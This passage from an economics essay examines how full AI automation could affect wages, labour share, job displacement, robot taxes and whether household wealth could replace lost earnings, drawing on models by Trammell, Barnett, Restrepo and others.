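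Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as early indicators and do not claim to have measured what AI caused. AI probably explains part of the fall in junior hiring, because the fall is concentrated where people use AI to replace tasks, a pattern we would not expect from interest rates or remote work. Evidence from outside the United States is also inconclusive. *The International AI Safety Report* cites a Danish study that found no discernible effect on overall employment, and *The Capability Transfer* (2026) quotes the European Central Bank as unable to attribute the weak position of young workers in the euro area to either AI or remote work.

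### Whose wages rise

The argument that wages will rise is strongest for the average worker. Average pay can keep growing as long as people are scarcer than machines and investment keeps up with automation. Two centuries of automation fit that pattern, but nobody has yet found a general rise in pay that is clearly due to AI.

The median worker's pay depends on how easily people can move to the tasks that remain. In a version of their model with workers of different skills, Korinek and Suh find that a shrinking group of stars could earn more and more while most of the workforce loses out. The median wage could then start to fall some time before the average does. Erdil's premise depends on the median rising, because he expects most people to have built up capital before wages collapse.

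Experienced workers whose jobs AI assists are the most likely to gain at first, though so far the evidence of gains is clearer for their employment than for their pay. They are also more likely than a 23-year-old to already own a house or have a pension. A young person who can't get a first job in an occupation exposed to AI misses both any higher pay and the years of saving from it.

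## Wages once machines can do all of the work

Under full automation, labour's share of output would almost certainly fall, but wages might still rise. Total wages are output multiplied by the labour share, so workers gain if output grows by a larger factor than the share shrinks. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year and pays workers 60. If output rises to 10,000 and the labour share falls to 1%, workers receive 100, two-thirds more than before. If the share falls to 0.5%, they receive 50, which is less than before.

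Erdil's third premise includes a forecast that wages will fall. Trammell went through the standard models to find which assumptions lead to that result.

### Returns to scale and substitution

In the simplest models, the answer depends on returns to scale and on how well machines substitute for people. Trammell's grid shows what happens to wages if people build a great many machines and nothing else makes workers more productive:

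| Returns to scale | Gross but not perfect substitutes | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | Could go either way | Wages fall |
| Constant | Wages rise | Could go either way |
| Increasing | Wages rise | Wages rise |

In his formulas, K is capital and L is labour, while A and B measure how productive each of them is. With constant returns to scale and imperfect substitution, output might be (√(AK) + √(BL))². This economy can run without workers, because output is still AK when L is zero. But people and machines do slightly different things, so an extra machine still makes a worker a little more useful. If B, L and AK all equal 1, output is 4 and the wage is 2, so the labour share is 50%. If AK rises to 100, output is 121 and the wage rises to 11, five and a half times as much, but the labour share falls to 9%.

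If machines and people are perfect substitutes, output under constant returns is AK + BL, where K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are the output of each machine and each worker. The wage is then B, however many machines there are. Adding machines makes their owners richer but doesn't change wages.

Wages reliably fall when machines are perfect substitutes for workers and returns are decreasing, as when everyone has to share the same land. If output is √(AK + BL), again with B and L at 1, then without machines output is 1 and the wage is 0.5. With AK at 99, output is 10 but the wage is 90% lower, at 0.05. Half of output goes to the landowner in both cases, so rent rises tenfold.

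Erdil is right, in his arbitrage argument, that no employer would go on paying a person more than an AI system costs, but the cost of the AI system can rise. If a robot can do a cleaner's job with a kilowatt-hour of electricity, electricity becomes far more valuable, and power companies can charge more for it. Trammell thinks people go wrong here by imagining automation in a single industry. When robots enter only one industry, its output becomes cheap compared with everything else, and pay there falls. If they enter every industry at once, all output expands together, and under constant returns nothing becomes scarce.

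Something similar may already have happened to computer chips. In his interview with Imas and Trammell, Patel said Nvidia's H100 AI chip costs more to rent now than it did three years ago. Better chips have come out since, but better AI models have made an hour of computing more useful.

Trammell considers constant returns a reasonable approximation near today's conditions, because only a small share of income goes to natural resources. But land might matter much more in an economy a hundred times larger.

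Trammell also rejects an estimate by Korinek and Suh that wages would settle at a low level once machines became perfect substitutes for workers. They took a two-parameter formula that roughly fits today's economy, then changed one parameter until substitution was perfect and held the other fixed. Trammell objects that they could just as well have held something else fixed and got a completely different wage. He reports that Korinek agreed there was no particular reason for the choice.

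### When capital stops helping workers

The grid treats all capital as alike, but an investor can buy a sewing machine for a tailor or put the same money into a factory with no staff. Trammell finds that economists tend to overlook this difference and conclude too quickly that more capital must raise wages.

He models it with two sectors. In one, each unit of capital produces A units of output without labour. In the other, people work with capital, and output is the square root of the product of capital and labour (the exponent on capital, α, is 0.5). Investors move capital between the sectors until it earns the same return in both.

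Suppose there is one worker and one unit of capital. While A is below 0.5, all the capital stays with the worker, who earns 0.5. When A reaches 1, three-quarters of it has moved to the unstaffed factory and the wage is 0.25. When A is 10, the worker has only 0.0025 units of capital and earns 0.025. Total output has risen tenfold, while the wage has fallen by 95%. Once capital has begun to move, the wage is 0.25/A. Saving more doesn't raise it, because any new capital also goes to the unstaffed factory.

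This fall in wages happens under constant returns and without perfect substitution, a combination for which the grid shows wages rising. Better technology for workers could prevent the fall. If it multiplies their productivity by B, the wage becomes 0.25 × B/A, which stays constant if B grows as fast as A. With an exponent of 0.35 instead of 0.5, B would need to grow only about half as fast as A. Wages therefore depend partly on whether inventors improve the tools people use or only the machines that work without people.

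Wages also depend on the price of robots. In another of Trammell's models, people and robots do the same work and need the same equipment, so adding robots affects wages much as population growth would. If equipment grows in proportion to the total number of human and robot workers, wages don't change. Wages rise if robots are expensive, because most of the new wealth then goes into equipment, which helps people too, and fall if robots are cheap. With an exponent of 0.35 on equipment, a tenfold fall in the capital needed to build a robot lowers the wage by 55%.

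### Scarce land and the limits of invention

Barnett (2025) argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that wages will probably fall too low to live on. He puts the chance at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. He published this at Epoch AI a few months before he co-founded Mechanize.

Barnett first considers a shortage of ordinary capital. The world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be an enormous undertaking. If AI workers multiply much faster than the factories and roads they use, each additional worker adds little output, and wages crash. But AI could also speed up construction and research. Barnett thinks wages may well keep rising for many years after AI can do every job.

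In the long run, he expects land and energy to become the constraint. Better methods can make up for scarce land only while people keep finding them. If productivity grew by 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would rise by a factor of about 10^129, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so innovation must eventually slow down. After that, adding workers and machines to the same land would push wages down, as population growth did before the Industrial Revolution.

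In those centuries, wages could not stay below subsistence for long. When they fell that low, workers died, employers had fewer to choose from, and pay recovered. AI systems would remove that floor, because their owners would keep running them at any wage that covered their energy and upkeep, which could be much less than the cost of feeding a person. If computers and crops competed for the same land, food might become so expensive that a day's pay would not cover a worker's meals.

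Under Barnett's own formula, this could take a very long time. Suppose land receives 10% of income. If the number of workers (people and AI systems together) and the stock of other capital both rise a hundredfold, wages fall by 37%, and a 58% improvement in methods would cancel the fall. Without any improvement, wages would fall by 90% only after a ten-billion-fold expansion. They would fall sooner if land were harder to replace than the formula assumes, because land's share of income would then grow as it became scarcer. Even so, an argument about the limits of physics does little to support odds of 1 in 3 within 20 years. Those odds must rest mostly on the shortage of factories and roads, which Barnett himself expects AI to ease.

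One reply to Barnett is that the formula should count AI as capital, since it is equipment that people buy and use, and that adding capital has raised wages throughout the industrial age. On this view, people will move up into management, first directing teams of AI systems, then running companies, and finally acting as a sort of board of directors for the whole economy.

Wages can fall even if AI is counted as capital. Trammell counts robots as capital in all his models, and wages fall in some of them. Earlier machines also needed people to run them, whereas under full automation an AI system could manage other AI systems for less than a human manager would cost. People might remain in charge as owners, but the income from that would not be wages.

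The same reply also treats low wages as a strange worry for a civilisation that has reached the limits of physics, since it could easily meet everyone's needs. Barnett accepts much of this. His forecast is about wages, not living standards, and he expects investments, welfare and charity to keep people comfortable.

### What a replacement costs

In *We Won’t be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks how much people could earn if AI could do any job given enough computing power. He assumes that computing power keeps growing but is never free. In his model, the most a worker can earn in the long run is the value of the computing power it would take to replace her.

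A machine that can do a worker's job limits her wage but doesn't bring it to zero. Suppose an AI system needs $12 of computing to do an hour of a bookkeeper's work. No firm will pay the bookkeeper more than $12 an hour. But if firms already use AI for some of their bookkeeping, they won't pay her much less either, because each hour she works frees $12 of computing for other uses.

Some jobs may also be left entirely to people. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality. The economy can't keep growing unless bottleneck work grows with it, so machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work. But the economy can grow without more potters or waiters, so firms may never automate those jobs. Even then, potters and waiters can't earn more than it would cost to replace them with machines, because at higher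 wages they would be replaced.

The labour share goes to zero in this model because computers come to supply far more computing power than human brains. A few billion brains, each performing 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second, add up to at most about 10^28 operations a second. Restrepo cites an estimate that computers could eventually reach 10^54 operations a second.

He nevertheless argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. If some workers moved to a town without AI and produced things the old way, they would earn what they used to earn, assuming constant returns. If this were more than they earned in the AI economy, moving them would raise total output. But firms in a competitive economy already arrange production to maximize output, so the workers must already be earning at least that much.

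This seems to contradict Trammell's two-sector model, where wages fall even with constant returns, but the two models differ in what workers need to produce on their own. Restrepo's economy before AI has no capital, so workers need only their skills. Trammell's tailor also needs a sewing machine, and investors will supply one only if it earns as high a return as the unstaffed factory. Restrepo acknowledges a similar problem with land and other scarce resources, for which the town would have to compete with the AI economy. He thinks the effect would be limited, partly because AI would help to produce more energy and usable land. He adds that wages and rents together would still rise, although a worker who owns no land could still be worse off.

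In *Discussion*, a published comment on Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) also object that he compares full automation with no automation, whereas today's workers already use a lot of machinery. Workers could be better off than people were before any automation and still lose by going from partial to full automation. The commenters doubt constant returns too, since materials such as rare earths might run short.

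The wage ceiling would be higher for some jobs than for others. Computers need relatively little computation to do mathematics but a lot to see, walk and handle objects, which people find easy. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds this difference to Restrepo's model. If physical work takes enough computing, a plumber would have a much higher wage ceiling than an accountant. People could then keep doing physical work for a long time, or for ever if computing power stops growing, and the labour share would stay above zero.

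High costs could also delay full automation. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision can already do. It found that employing people for these tasks would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Full automation, as defined here, requires machines to be cheaper than people at every task, so high costs affect when wages meet the ceiling more than whether they do.

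### Comparative advantage

Some economists answer fears about automation by pointing out that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work to do it than someone else would. This can be true even if a machine is better at every task.

Suppose a robot in an orchard can pick 100 kilos of apples or pack 50 boxes in an hour. A person can pick 10 kilos or pack one box. The robot is ten times as fast at picking and fifty times as fast at packing, so the orchard does best if the person picks. If the robot costs $3 an hour, an hour of her picking saves the orchard a tenth of an hour of robot time, worth 30 cents. An hour of her packing would save only 6 cents.

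Specialising has increased the value of her work fivefold. Comparative advantage guarantees this gain, but it doesn't guarantee that 30 cents an hour will feed her. Robots would probably make food cheaper too, so she might manage, but she might not if land had become very expensive. Barnett likewise says that anyone can find a job if they will accept a low enough wage, but few would be reassured by one that doesn't pay for food.

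The principle compares trade with no trade. When two countries trade, either could stop and live off its own land and factories, so neither will accept terms that leave it worse off than not trading. A worker with no land or tools can produce almost nothing alone, so even a tiny wage is an improvement.

People also can't rely on AI systems to leave certain tasks to them. Restrepo points out that when a large country trades with a small one, the large country may keep producing both goods, and its costs then set their relative prices. AI would be in the large country's position in a fully automated economy, so it might keep doing the same tasks as people.

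Even a person with a comparative advantage might not find a job, because employing people costs firms more than their wages. Patel suggested in the interview that companies would organise production around AI systems that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in ways people can't follow. Trammell agreed. Firms now hesitate to automate part of a job when a machine's mistakes would spoil the rest. For the same reason, they might one day refuse to give part of a job to a slow, error-prone human, even one who worked for free.

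### Paying for a human

All these arguments assume that customers care only about the result. If they want a human to do the work, a machine can't fully replace a human worker at any price. In the April 2026 essay *What will be scarce?*, Imas argues that such demand will keep many people employed.

He begins with Starbucks. Machines can make coffee, and the company spent years automating its cafés and cutting staff before deciding this had been a mistake. It is now hiring more baristas per shop and removing some of the automation. Its chief executive credits handwritten notes on cups, ceramic mugs and better seats with persuading customers to stay longer. This is suggestive, but two of those three improvements, the mugs and the seats, aren't service by baristas. The company was also choosing between baristas and today's machines, which can't yet chat with customers or wipe tables.

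Imas uses the term *relational sector* for the part of the economy where people are paying partly for the involvement of a human. He includes teaching, nursing, childcare, therapy and hospitality along with the arts. A doctor's job could belong to it even if the doctor only told patients their diagnosis and comforted them, and AI did everything else.

Imas expects spending to move to this sector, as it earlier moved from food to services. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, compared with less than 2% today. He cites a study by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that attributes more than three-quarters of such shifts to rising incomes and only about a quarter to changes in relative prices. Rich households already spend a larger share of their budgets on restaurants, entertainment and education. If AI makes everyone richer, Imas expects more people to spend as the rich do now.

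In an experiment with Kristof Madarasz, Imas found that people would pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that some others, chosen at random, would not be able to buy it. In a later experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a print made by a person but only 21% to one made by AI. Imas thinks buyers see anything AI makes as easy to reproduce. The desire to have what others can't is also hard to satisfy, so he expects it to keep creating demand however rich people become.

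The experiments show that some buyers value human work in itself, but art prints are especially likely to show this preference because people buy art partly for its connection to the artist. They may care much less who files their taxes. Restrepo doubts that people would still prefer human work if the AI's were much better. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". Thompson and colleagues reply with the example of sport, where spectators pay to see human effort, which no amount of computing could supply.

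Imas says the sectors he has in mind employ nearly 50 million Americans. But people do those jobs today mainly because machines can't. We don't know how many would keep their jobs if a robot could teach or nurse equally well.

### New things to buy

In an essay for Forethought, *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell shows how labour's share of spending could rise as machine-made goods become abundant, even if people have only a mild preference for human services. He imagines people who get at most 10 units of satisfaction from machine-made goods and at most 1 from human services. Each additional unit of goods or services adds less satisfaction than the one before. If each person has 1 unit of human services, labour receives 9% of spending when they also have 1 unit of machine-made goods, 52% when they have 5, and 99% when they have 10. By then another unit of machine-made goods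 adds almost nothing, so people spend nearly all their money on human services.

He doesn't expect it to happen, mainly because companies will keep inventing new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would then spend everything on singers. Singers still receive almost none of our spending today, because people invented cars and smartphones. Coca-Cola's original drink has a loyal following and a maker that controls the supply, but its share of American soda sales has fallen from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% as other companies invented new drinks. Advanced AI would presumably invent new products faster than people do.

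Time also limits demand for human performers, because an hour spent watching them can't be spent on something else. Trammell points out that people who prefer Waymo's driverless taxis wouldn't ride with a human driver even for free. If machine-made entertainment becomes good enough, people might also turn down free tickets to see human performers.

Other things besides human work would also stay scarce, including beaches, historical artefacts and minerals, and people and governments might spend without limit on lawsuits, weapons or longer lives. Mining makes up 1.2% of the American economy, slightly more than arts, entertainment and recreation at 1.1%, so it is not obvious that performers would be the ones to benefit.

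Imas replies by pointing to billionaires, who buy handmade clothes and art and hire people to cook for them. Trammell answers in the comments under the essay that this shows only what rich people want from the goods available now. A medieval lord spent much of his income on servants and musicians, but an American today who is far richer than most medieval people spends very little on either. Imas himself cites research by Joachim Hubmer that partly supports Trammell's point. Hubmer found that richer households do buy more labour-intensive goods, but that technology has still pushed the American labour share down.

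Imas and Trammell disagree less than it may seem. Imas accepts that the labour share may shrink, and claims only that it won't reach zero and that human services will remain a substantial part of rich economies. He is less hopeful about poorer countries that depend on making goods for export. Trammell's essay is about the labour share, and he thinks wages could rise while that share falls. If the economy grew a hundredfold, total wages could be higher than they are today even if they were only 1% of it. Much of that might go to a few stars, though, because people would pay a great deal to watch Magnus Carlsen play chess but very little to watch an average player.

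Demand for human services would also depend on what the owners of machines do with their money. In the interview, Patel pointed out that baristas and teachers would spend part of their wages on machine-made goods, but machines would not buy coffee in return. Human workers would therefore need a steady flow of spending from owners. But today's richest people hold much of their wealth in shares that they keep. Trammell added that those who never tire of accumulating capital will save the most, so in the long run they will own most of it. If they want data centres and spacecraft more than human company, little of their money will reach other people as wages. Imas countered that returns on investment would fall if capital became plentiful enough, which would give the rich more reason to spend.

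Nobody has the data to settle this. Imas proposes asking customers how much more they would pay for a service if a human did one part of it, and repeating the question across the economy. The answers would show which jobs are relational today, but not how people will choose once AI offers products that nobody has yet imagined. Trammell bases his forecast on that possibility.

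## How the speed of automation affects those who lose work

Suppose two countries automate the same work with the same machines, one over five years and the other over twenty. They are equally productive once the change is over, but more people in the faster country will have lost a job mid-career.

People change occupation slowly. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, estimate that American workers in routine jobs, the kind that machines can most easily do, moved to other work at 2.7% a year, so it would take about 26 years for half of them to leave. They cite a study by Cortes, which found that the wages of people who held routine jobs in 1985 had fallen 16% by 2007 relative to those of similar workers in other occupations.

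People who lose their jobs also have trouble borrowing. A clerk who could earn her old salary again after three years of nursing school might be willing to live on a loan until then, but few banks would lend to her based on a job she doesn't have yet.

The speed of automation also affects how severe Barnett's shortage of factories and roads would be. Suppose AI doubles the number of workers, AI systems need the same equipment as people, and the stock of equipment grows by 4% a year. With the usual exponent of 0.35 on equipment, wages would be 16% lower if the doubling takes five years but 3% higher if it takes twenty. Faster building would narrow the difference.

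### Five years or twenty

An imaginary insurer employs 1,000 claims clerks, with equal numbers at every age from 25 to 64. Each year 25 retire and the insurer hires 25 replacements. AI will eliminate half of the jobs.

If an insurer automates 500 clerical jobs over twenty years and 25 clerks retire each year, retirements match the jobs lost and the insurer only has to stop recruiting. If it automates them over five years, 100 jobs disappear each year, so it has to dismiss 75 clerks a year, or 375 in all. If another 2.7% of clerks leave for other work each year and the insurer dismisses its newest clerks first, the total falls to about 280. Over twenty years, so many clerks would leave for other work that the insurer would have to keep recruiting.

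Retirement protects the clerks but not the people who would have replaced them. If the insurer recruits nobody for twenty years, 500 young people have to find something else to do. *Displacement Is Endogenous*, an October 2026 simulation of a labour market, separates the effect of dismissals from that of reduced hiring. When AI workers cost 70% of the human wage, firms that began with 250 positions employed about 12 fewer people than they would have without AI. When firms could not dismiss anyone, they still employed 5 fewer, because AI workers won openings that people would otherwise have filled. Still, a 22-year-old who can't become a clerk has usually lost less than a 50-year-old clerk who loses the job.

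If 1,000 clerks retired at a steady rate over forty years and none were replaced, AI could take over all their jobs in that time without anyone being laid off. If AI took over the jobs in twenty years instead, 500 clerks would retire and the other 500 would lose their work. Erdil's guess is that AI will be able to do all remote work by 2045, which would leave about half of the forty years.

### Temporary taxes on automation

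*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) models workers who have to wait for a chance to change occupation, may spend time unemployed or retraining, and can't borrow freely. A displaced worker who expects her pay to recover needs a dollar now much more than a dollar in ten years. A firm deciding whether to automate weighs present against future profits at the market interest rate, and ignores that her income falls when she most needs the money. Firms therefore automate too fast, even by the standards of a government that doesn't care about inequality.

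Beraja and Zorzi fitted their model to American data, including wages since 1980. The best policy in the model is a tax on automation that starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and disappears by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years to get halfway instead of 16. Displaced workers gain as much as they would from a 0.8% rise in consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations 0.08%. Society as a whole gains 0.2%.

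Paying displaced workers about $20,000 each would help them just as much. Beraja and Zorzi consider this expensive because the total would be orders of magnitude more than the United States budgets for Trade Adjustment Assistance, which supports workers who lose their jobs to imports. But that programme is tiny. Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that its payments rose by less than one cent for every dollar workers lost to trade.

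Lehr and Restrepo also recommend a temporary tax. In their model, people who compete with a machine earn whatever the machine costs. If a machine does an hour of data entry for $10, a 10% tax on it raises a clerk's wage from $10 to $11. A small tax costs the economy little because it prevents only machine work that was barely worth doing, and because the government can share out the revenue. As clerks find other jobs, fewer of them benefit, so the government phases the tax out. For American routine jobs, the best tax would have been 7.5 to 10% from 1985 to 1995, followed by a gradual decline. This would have turned a 1 to 3% loss in those workers' welfare into a gain of up to 1%.

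If workers could change industries more easily, there would be less reason to automate slowly. Lehr and Restrepo applied the same method to Colombia, which cut its tariffs by 37.5% in two years from 1990. They conclude that a quarter of the original tariffs should still have been in place a decade later. Such a quick cut would have made sense if 20% of workers left the affected industries each year, but about 3% did.

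Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, whose work Lehr and Restrepo summarise, also favour a robot tax that falls to zero once the affected workers have retired. In their model, firms automate efficiently without the tax, so the tax reduces inequality but also lowers output. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, the tax corrects a market failure that arises when people can't borrow.

The tax would have to fall on machines that replace people, since other equipment makes workers more productive. In *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, Atolia, Holland and Kreamer (2024) find that workers voting on taxes would choose lower taxes on capital as a whole while automation is under way, and somewhat higher ones only in the long run.

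Taxing machines also has different effects from inventing them more slowly. If slower progress leaves the data-entry machine costing $11 an hour instead of $10, the clerk still earns the extra dollar, but the machine uses another dollar of resources every hour and the government collects nothing. Lehr and Restrepo find no gain from slower technological progress in any of the cases they tested, even without a tax. With the best tax in place, faster progress always helps, because the government can use the tax to delay adoption. Their results therefore support inventing quickly, as developers want to do, provided that governments are willing to slow adoption.

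It is unclear how far these results apply to full automation. Both models cover technology that takes over some occupations and leaves others for people to move into. Beraja and Zorzi's argument also depends on displaced workers expecting their pay to recover. Workers who expect all wages to collapse have no reason to borrow against future pay and should save instead. Slower automation would still give them more years of wages to save from, but neither model measures that benefit.

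### The layoff trap

Workers are also customers, so layoffs can reduce sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that competing firms will automate more than is good even for their own shareholders, because each firm keeps all the savings from a layoff but bears only part of the lost sales.

Suppose seven firms each pay $100 a day to have a task done, and AI could do it for $30. Their workers spend half their income on what the seven firms sell, and a worker who loses her job recovers 30% of her pay through new work or benefits. Automating a task saves a firm $70 a day but cuts spending at the seven firms by $35. The firm itself loses only a seventh of that, or $5. Some tasks are harder to hand over than others, so each firm automates until handing over the next task would cost $65 a day. If the seven firms decided together, they would stop at $35. With very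 many firms, each would ignore the lost spending and continue to $70, automating twice as many tasks as is best for the group.

A promise among firms to hold back wouldn't last, because each firm would gain by breaking it. A proportional tax on profits wouldn't help either, because the choice that earns a firm the most before the tax also earns it the most afterwards. In this example, a tax of $30 on each automated task would make every firm stop at $35. The government could spend the revenue on retraining, and the tax could then shrink as displaced workers recovered more of their pay, reaching zero if they recovered all of it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model a single decision rather than a transition, but they expect this recovery to take time, so the speed of automation matters here too.

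The result depends heavily on what happens to the $70. In the basic model, owners spend none of it on the firms' products. If they spent half their profits there, the seven firms would stop at about $61 instead of $65, which narrows the gap without closing it. But money that owners spend or invest elsewhere still goes to somebody. When offices lay people off, a nearby restaurant loses customers, while a builder of data centres gains some. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that adding more industries would make the problem worse because laid-off workers cut their spending on everything, but this argument leaves out the builder's gain.

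Imas made a similar point to Patel about a scenario by Citrini Research, in which AI layoffs shrink the whole economy. For that to happen, the owners who receive the money would have to want nothing more and also stop investing, and he considers both very unlikely. This is a good reason to doubt that the economy would shrink, but it doesn't rule out excessive automation in particular industries. To detect this, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits in an industry that is laying off many people. They acknowledge that layoffs have not yet been large or fast enough for a clear test.

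### The messy middle

In the same interview, Patel raised the *messy middle*, a scenario Molly Kinder has written about in which many people lose their jobs to AI before it has created enough wealth to compensate them easily. He wondered whether a faster transition might then be better for them.

Suppose an accountant on $60,000 a year loses her job to an AI system that costs $54,000 a year to run, and the best job she can find pays $40,000. Her employer and its customers gain $6,000 between them, while she loses $20,000, so even a tax that took the whole gain couldn't make up her loss. Once the system costs less than $40,000, the gain exceeds the loss. The fall from $60,000 to $40,000 takes seven months if the system's cost halves every year, but nearly three years if it halves every five years. Slower progress therefore prolongs the period in which the gain is too small to compensate workers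 like her.

Patel came to share Trammell's doubts about this scenario, because an AI able to replace every software engineer could probably replace accountants and analysts too, and the savings would then be large.

Even a government with enough money would have to decide whom to pay. Patel asked whether voters would agree to send $200,000 a year to a laid-off engineer at Meta when most of them earn much less. Officials would also struggle to tell whether someone had lost a job to AI or for another reason. Paying everyone avoids that problem but leaves less for each person who lost work.

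Imas thinks a slow "drip" of job losses could be one of the worst outcomes politically. Governments spent quickly when Covid struck, and he expects they would also treat a sudden rise in unemployment of two or three percentage points as an emergency. They did not treat the loss of telephone operators' jobs that way, because exchanges took twenty years to replace the operators even though the technology already existed. On this view, the insurer that sheds 25 jobs a year might spare its own clerks while nobody notices young people settling for worse-paid work.

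A crisis might get people help sooner, but emergency payments are usually temporary, and someone who has to start again at 50 may need support for years. The gradual job losses Imas describes are also unplanned. In Lehr and Restrepo's version of gradual automation, a tax supports the wages of people still in the old jobs and raises money while they look for new ones. The case for slowing automation is much weaker if the government does nothing with the extra time.

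### Slowing down alone

A country that taxed automation when others did not could still lose the work. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn that firms might automate abroad, and they suggest either an international agreement or a border charge like those some governments use for carbon. The risk varies by industry. A nursing home has to care for its residents where they live, but an insurer could send its claims to an overseas company that uses AI. The insurer's clerks would then lose their jobs as quickly as they would have without the tax, and their government would collect nothing from it. A border charge would require customs officials to work out how much of an imported service AI had done.

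Paying displaced workers directly creates less of this problem, because it doesn't make machines more expensive at home. Lehr and Restrepo find that if a government could identify those workers cheaply, it would have no need to tax automation for their sake. For losses on the scale of past automation, better payments therefore look more promising than delaying automation. This is less clear if nearly everyone's job is at risk, because the payments would have to last much longer and far fewer people would still be earning wages to help fund them.

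## Whether people could live on what they own

Erdil's third premise is that by the time wages fall, people will own enough capital to live on. In *Life after work*, Barnett and colleagues add that people won't need to own much. Most families own something, such as a house or a retirement account, though it provides only a small part of their income today. They argue that full automation would make the world so much richer that "owning even small amounts of capital" would probably pay for a comfortable retirement. They make an exception for people who own almost nothing, because those people would have only their wages and some might starve.

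### Who owns what now

The Federal Reserve surveys American families' finances every three years. In 2025 the median family had a net worth (assets minus debts) of $215,900, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Incomes are up, but debt payments are squeezing more households*. The average was much higher, at $1.24 million, because a small number of very rich families pull it up. Two-thirds of families owned their homes. Only 56% held any stocks, even counting retirement accounts, and the median holding among families with stocks was $77,400.

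The poorest quarter of families had a median net worth of $1,700, down from $3,800 in 2022, according to Money Talks News' *Americans’ Wealth and Income Are Up, but Credit Card Debt Is Too*.

The Fed also combines the survey with national totals to estimate every quarter how the country's wealth is divided (St. Louis Fed, *Share of Financial Assets Held by the Top 1%*, 2026). On the latest figures, the richest 1% of households hold 32.5% of the wealth, the most since the series began in 1989, and the poorest half hold 2.3% (Beren, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*, 2026). In 1990 the top 1% held 22.5% (The Spokesman-Review, *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%*). The poorest half's share averages roughly $60,000 per household, and many of those households have far less.

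Company shares are even more concentrated. The richest 1% of households own more than half of them and the richest tenth own more than 87%, according to McGeever in *ROI-Move over real estate, Wall St now drives US spending*. The richest 1% own 88 times more stock than the bottom half, according to Duprey (2026) in *The Richest 1% of Americans Own 88 Times More Stock*.

The world's 500 richest people together own nearly $12 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Rich Americans had a good 2025. Everyone else fell behind*. That is about three times as much as the poorest 68 million American households own. Trammell and Patel describe the United States as more unequal than other developed countries, but add that wealth has been much more concentrated than income in every time and place with records.

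Their essay says that 42% of Americans held no stocks in 2022, which matches the Fed's survey, but the proportion had risen to 44% by 2025. It also says that about 25% have no wealth or are in debt overall, which looks too high, at least for families. If the median in the poorest quarter is $1,700, only an eighth of families have less than that, so fewer than an eighth can have nothing or be in debt.

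Their third figure is a Gini coefficient of 0.75 for wealth. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell first cited 0.83, from a report by the bank UBS, and lowered it after UBS took the report offline. But 0.75 is probably too low. In late 2025 the top 1% held nearly as much wealth as the bottom 90%. Even if wealth were equal within each of four groups (the bottom half, the next 40%, the next 9% and the top 1%), the groups' shares would give a Gini coefficient of about 0.74. Wealth is far from equal within those groups, so the true figure is likely to be nearer 0.8.

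### What $50,000 would earn

A household with $50,000 of capital, a little below the average for the poorest half, earns $2,000 a year from it at a 4% return after wear and tear. If full automation raised the return to 30%, it would earn $15,000. A couple with a paid-off house might live on that, especially if machines had made most goods cheaper, but it is less than a fifth of the median family's current income of $82,200.

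The next table shows the same calculation for families in the 2025 survey. The figures by age come from CBS News' *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S*. The calculation is generous because it counts everything a family owns as earning the full return.

| Family | Median net worth | Yearly income at 4% | Yearly income at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest quarter | $1,700 | $68 | $510 |
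| Head under 35 | $33,000 | $1,320 | $9,900 |
| All families | $215,900 | $8,636 | $64,770 |
| Head 75 or over | $504,000 | $20,160 | $151,200 |

At 30%, the median family could live on what it owns, though on less than it has now. Most young families could not, and the poorest quarter would get almost nothing.

Suppose the economy grows by 25% a year, and the household with $50,000 spends all of its $15,000 income every year. Its capital never grows, so its income stays the same. If prices don't change, it lives as well in the tenth year as in the first. But its share of the economy halves in about three years and falls to about an eight-hundredth of its original size after thirty.

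To keep its share, the household would have to grow its capital by 25% a year too. It would reinvest $12,500 of the first year's $15,000 and have $2,500 left to spend, hardly more than it earned at 4%. Its spending would then rise by 25% a year but take about eight years to reach $15,000.

Having enough to live on is therefore much easier than keeping one's share, and *Life after work* promises only enough to live on. A falling share need not make anyone poorer if factories can produce more of whatever people want, but it matters more for things in fixed supply. To rent a flat near the sea, the household has to bid against people who get 25% richer every year while its own income stays constant.

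Small owners would gain most from being able to leave their savings invested. At a 30% return, $50,000 would grow to about $186,000 in five years and then earn $56,000 a year. Even $1,700 would grow to about $87,000 in fifteen years. But a family can leave its savings alone only if it has something else to live on, and the poorest families are the least able to wait. Small holdings are therefore much more likely to be enough to live on if returns rise several years before wages fall.

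### Why a small owner might miss the boom

The 30% in these examples is what someone would earn by buying new machines at cost. Assets that people already own may earn much less. Suppose the household's $50,000 is in a bond that pays $2,000 a year forever. When new investments earn 30%, nobody will pay more than about $6,700 for that bond, since $6,700 invested elsewhere would also bring in $2,000 a year. The household still gets its $2,000 a year, but it can't sell the bond for $50,000 and buy robots with the money.

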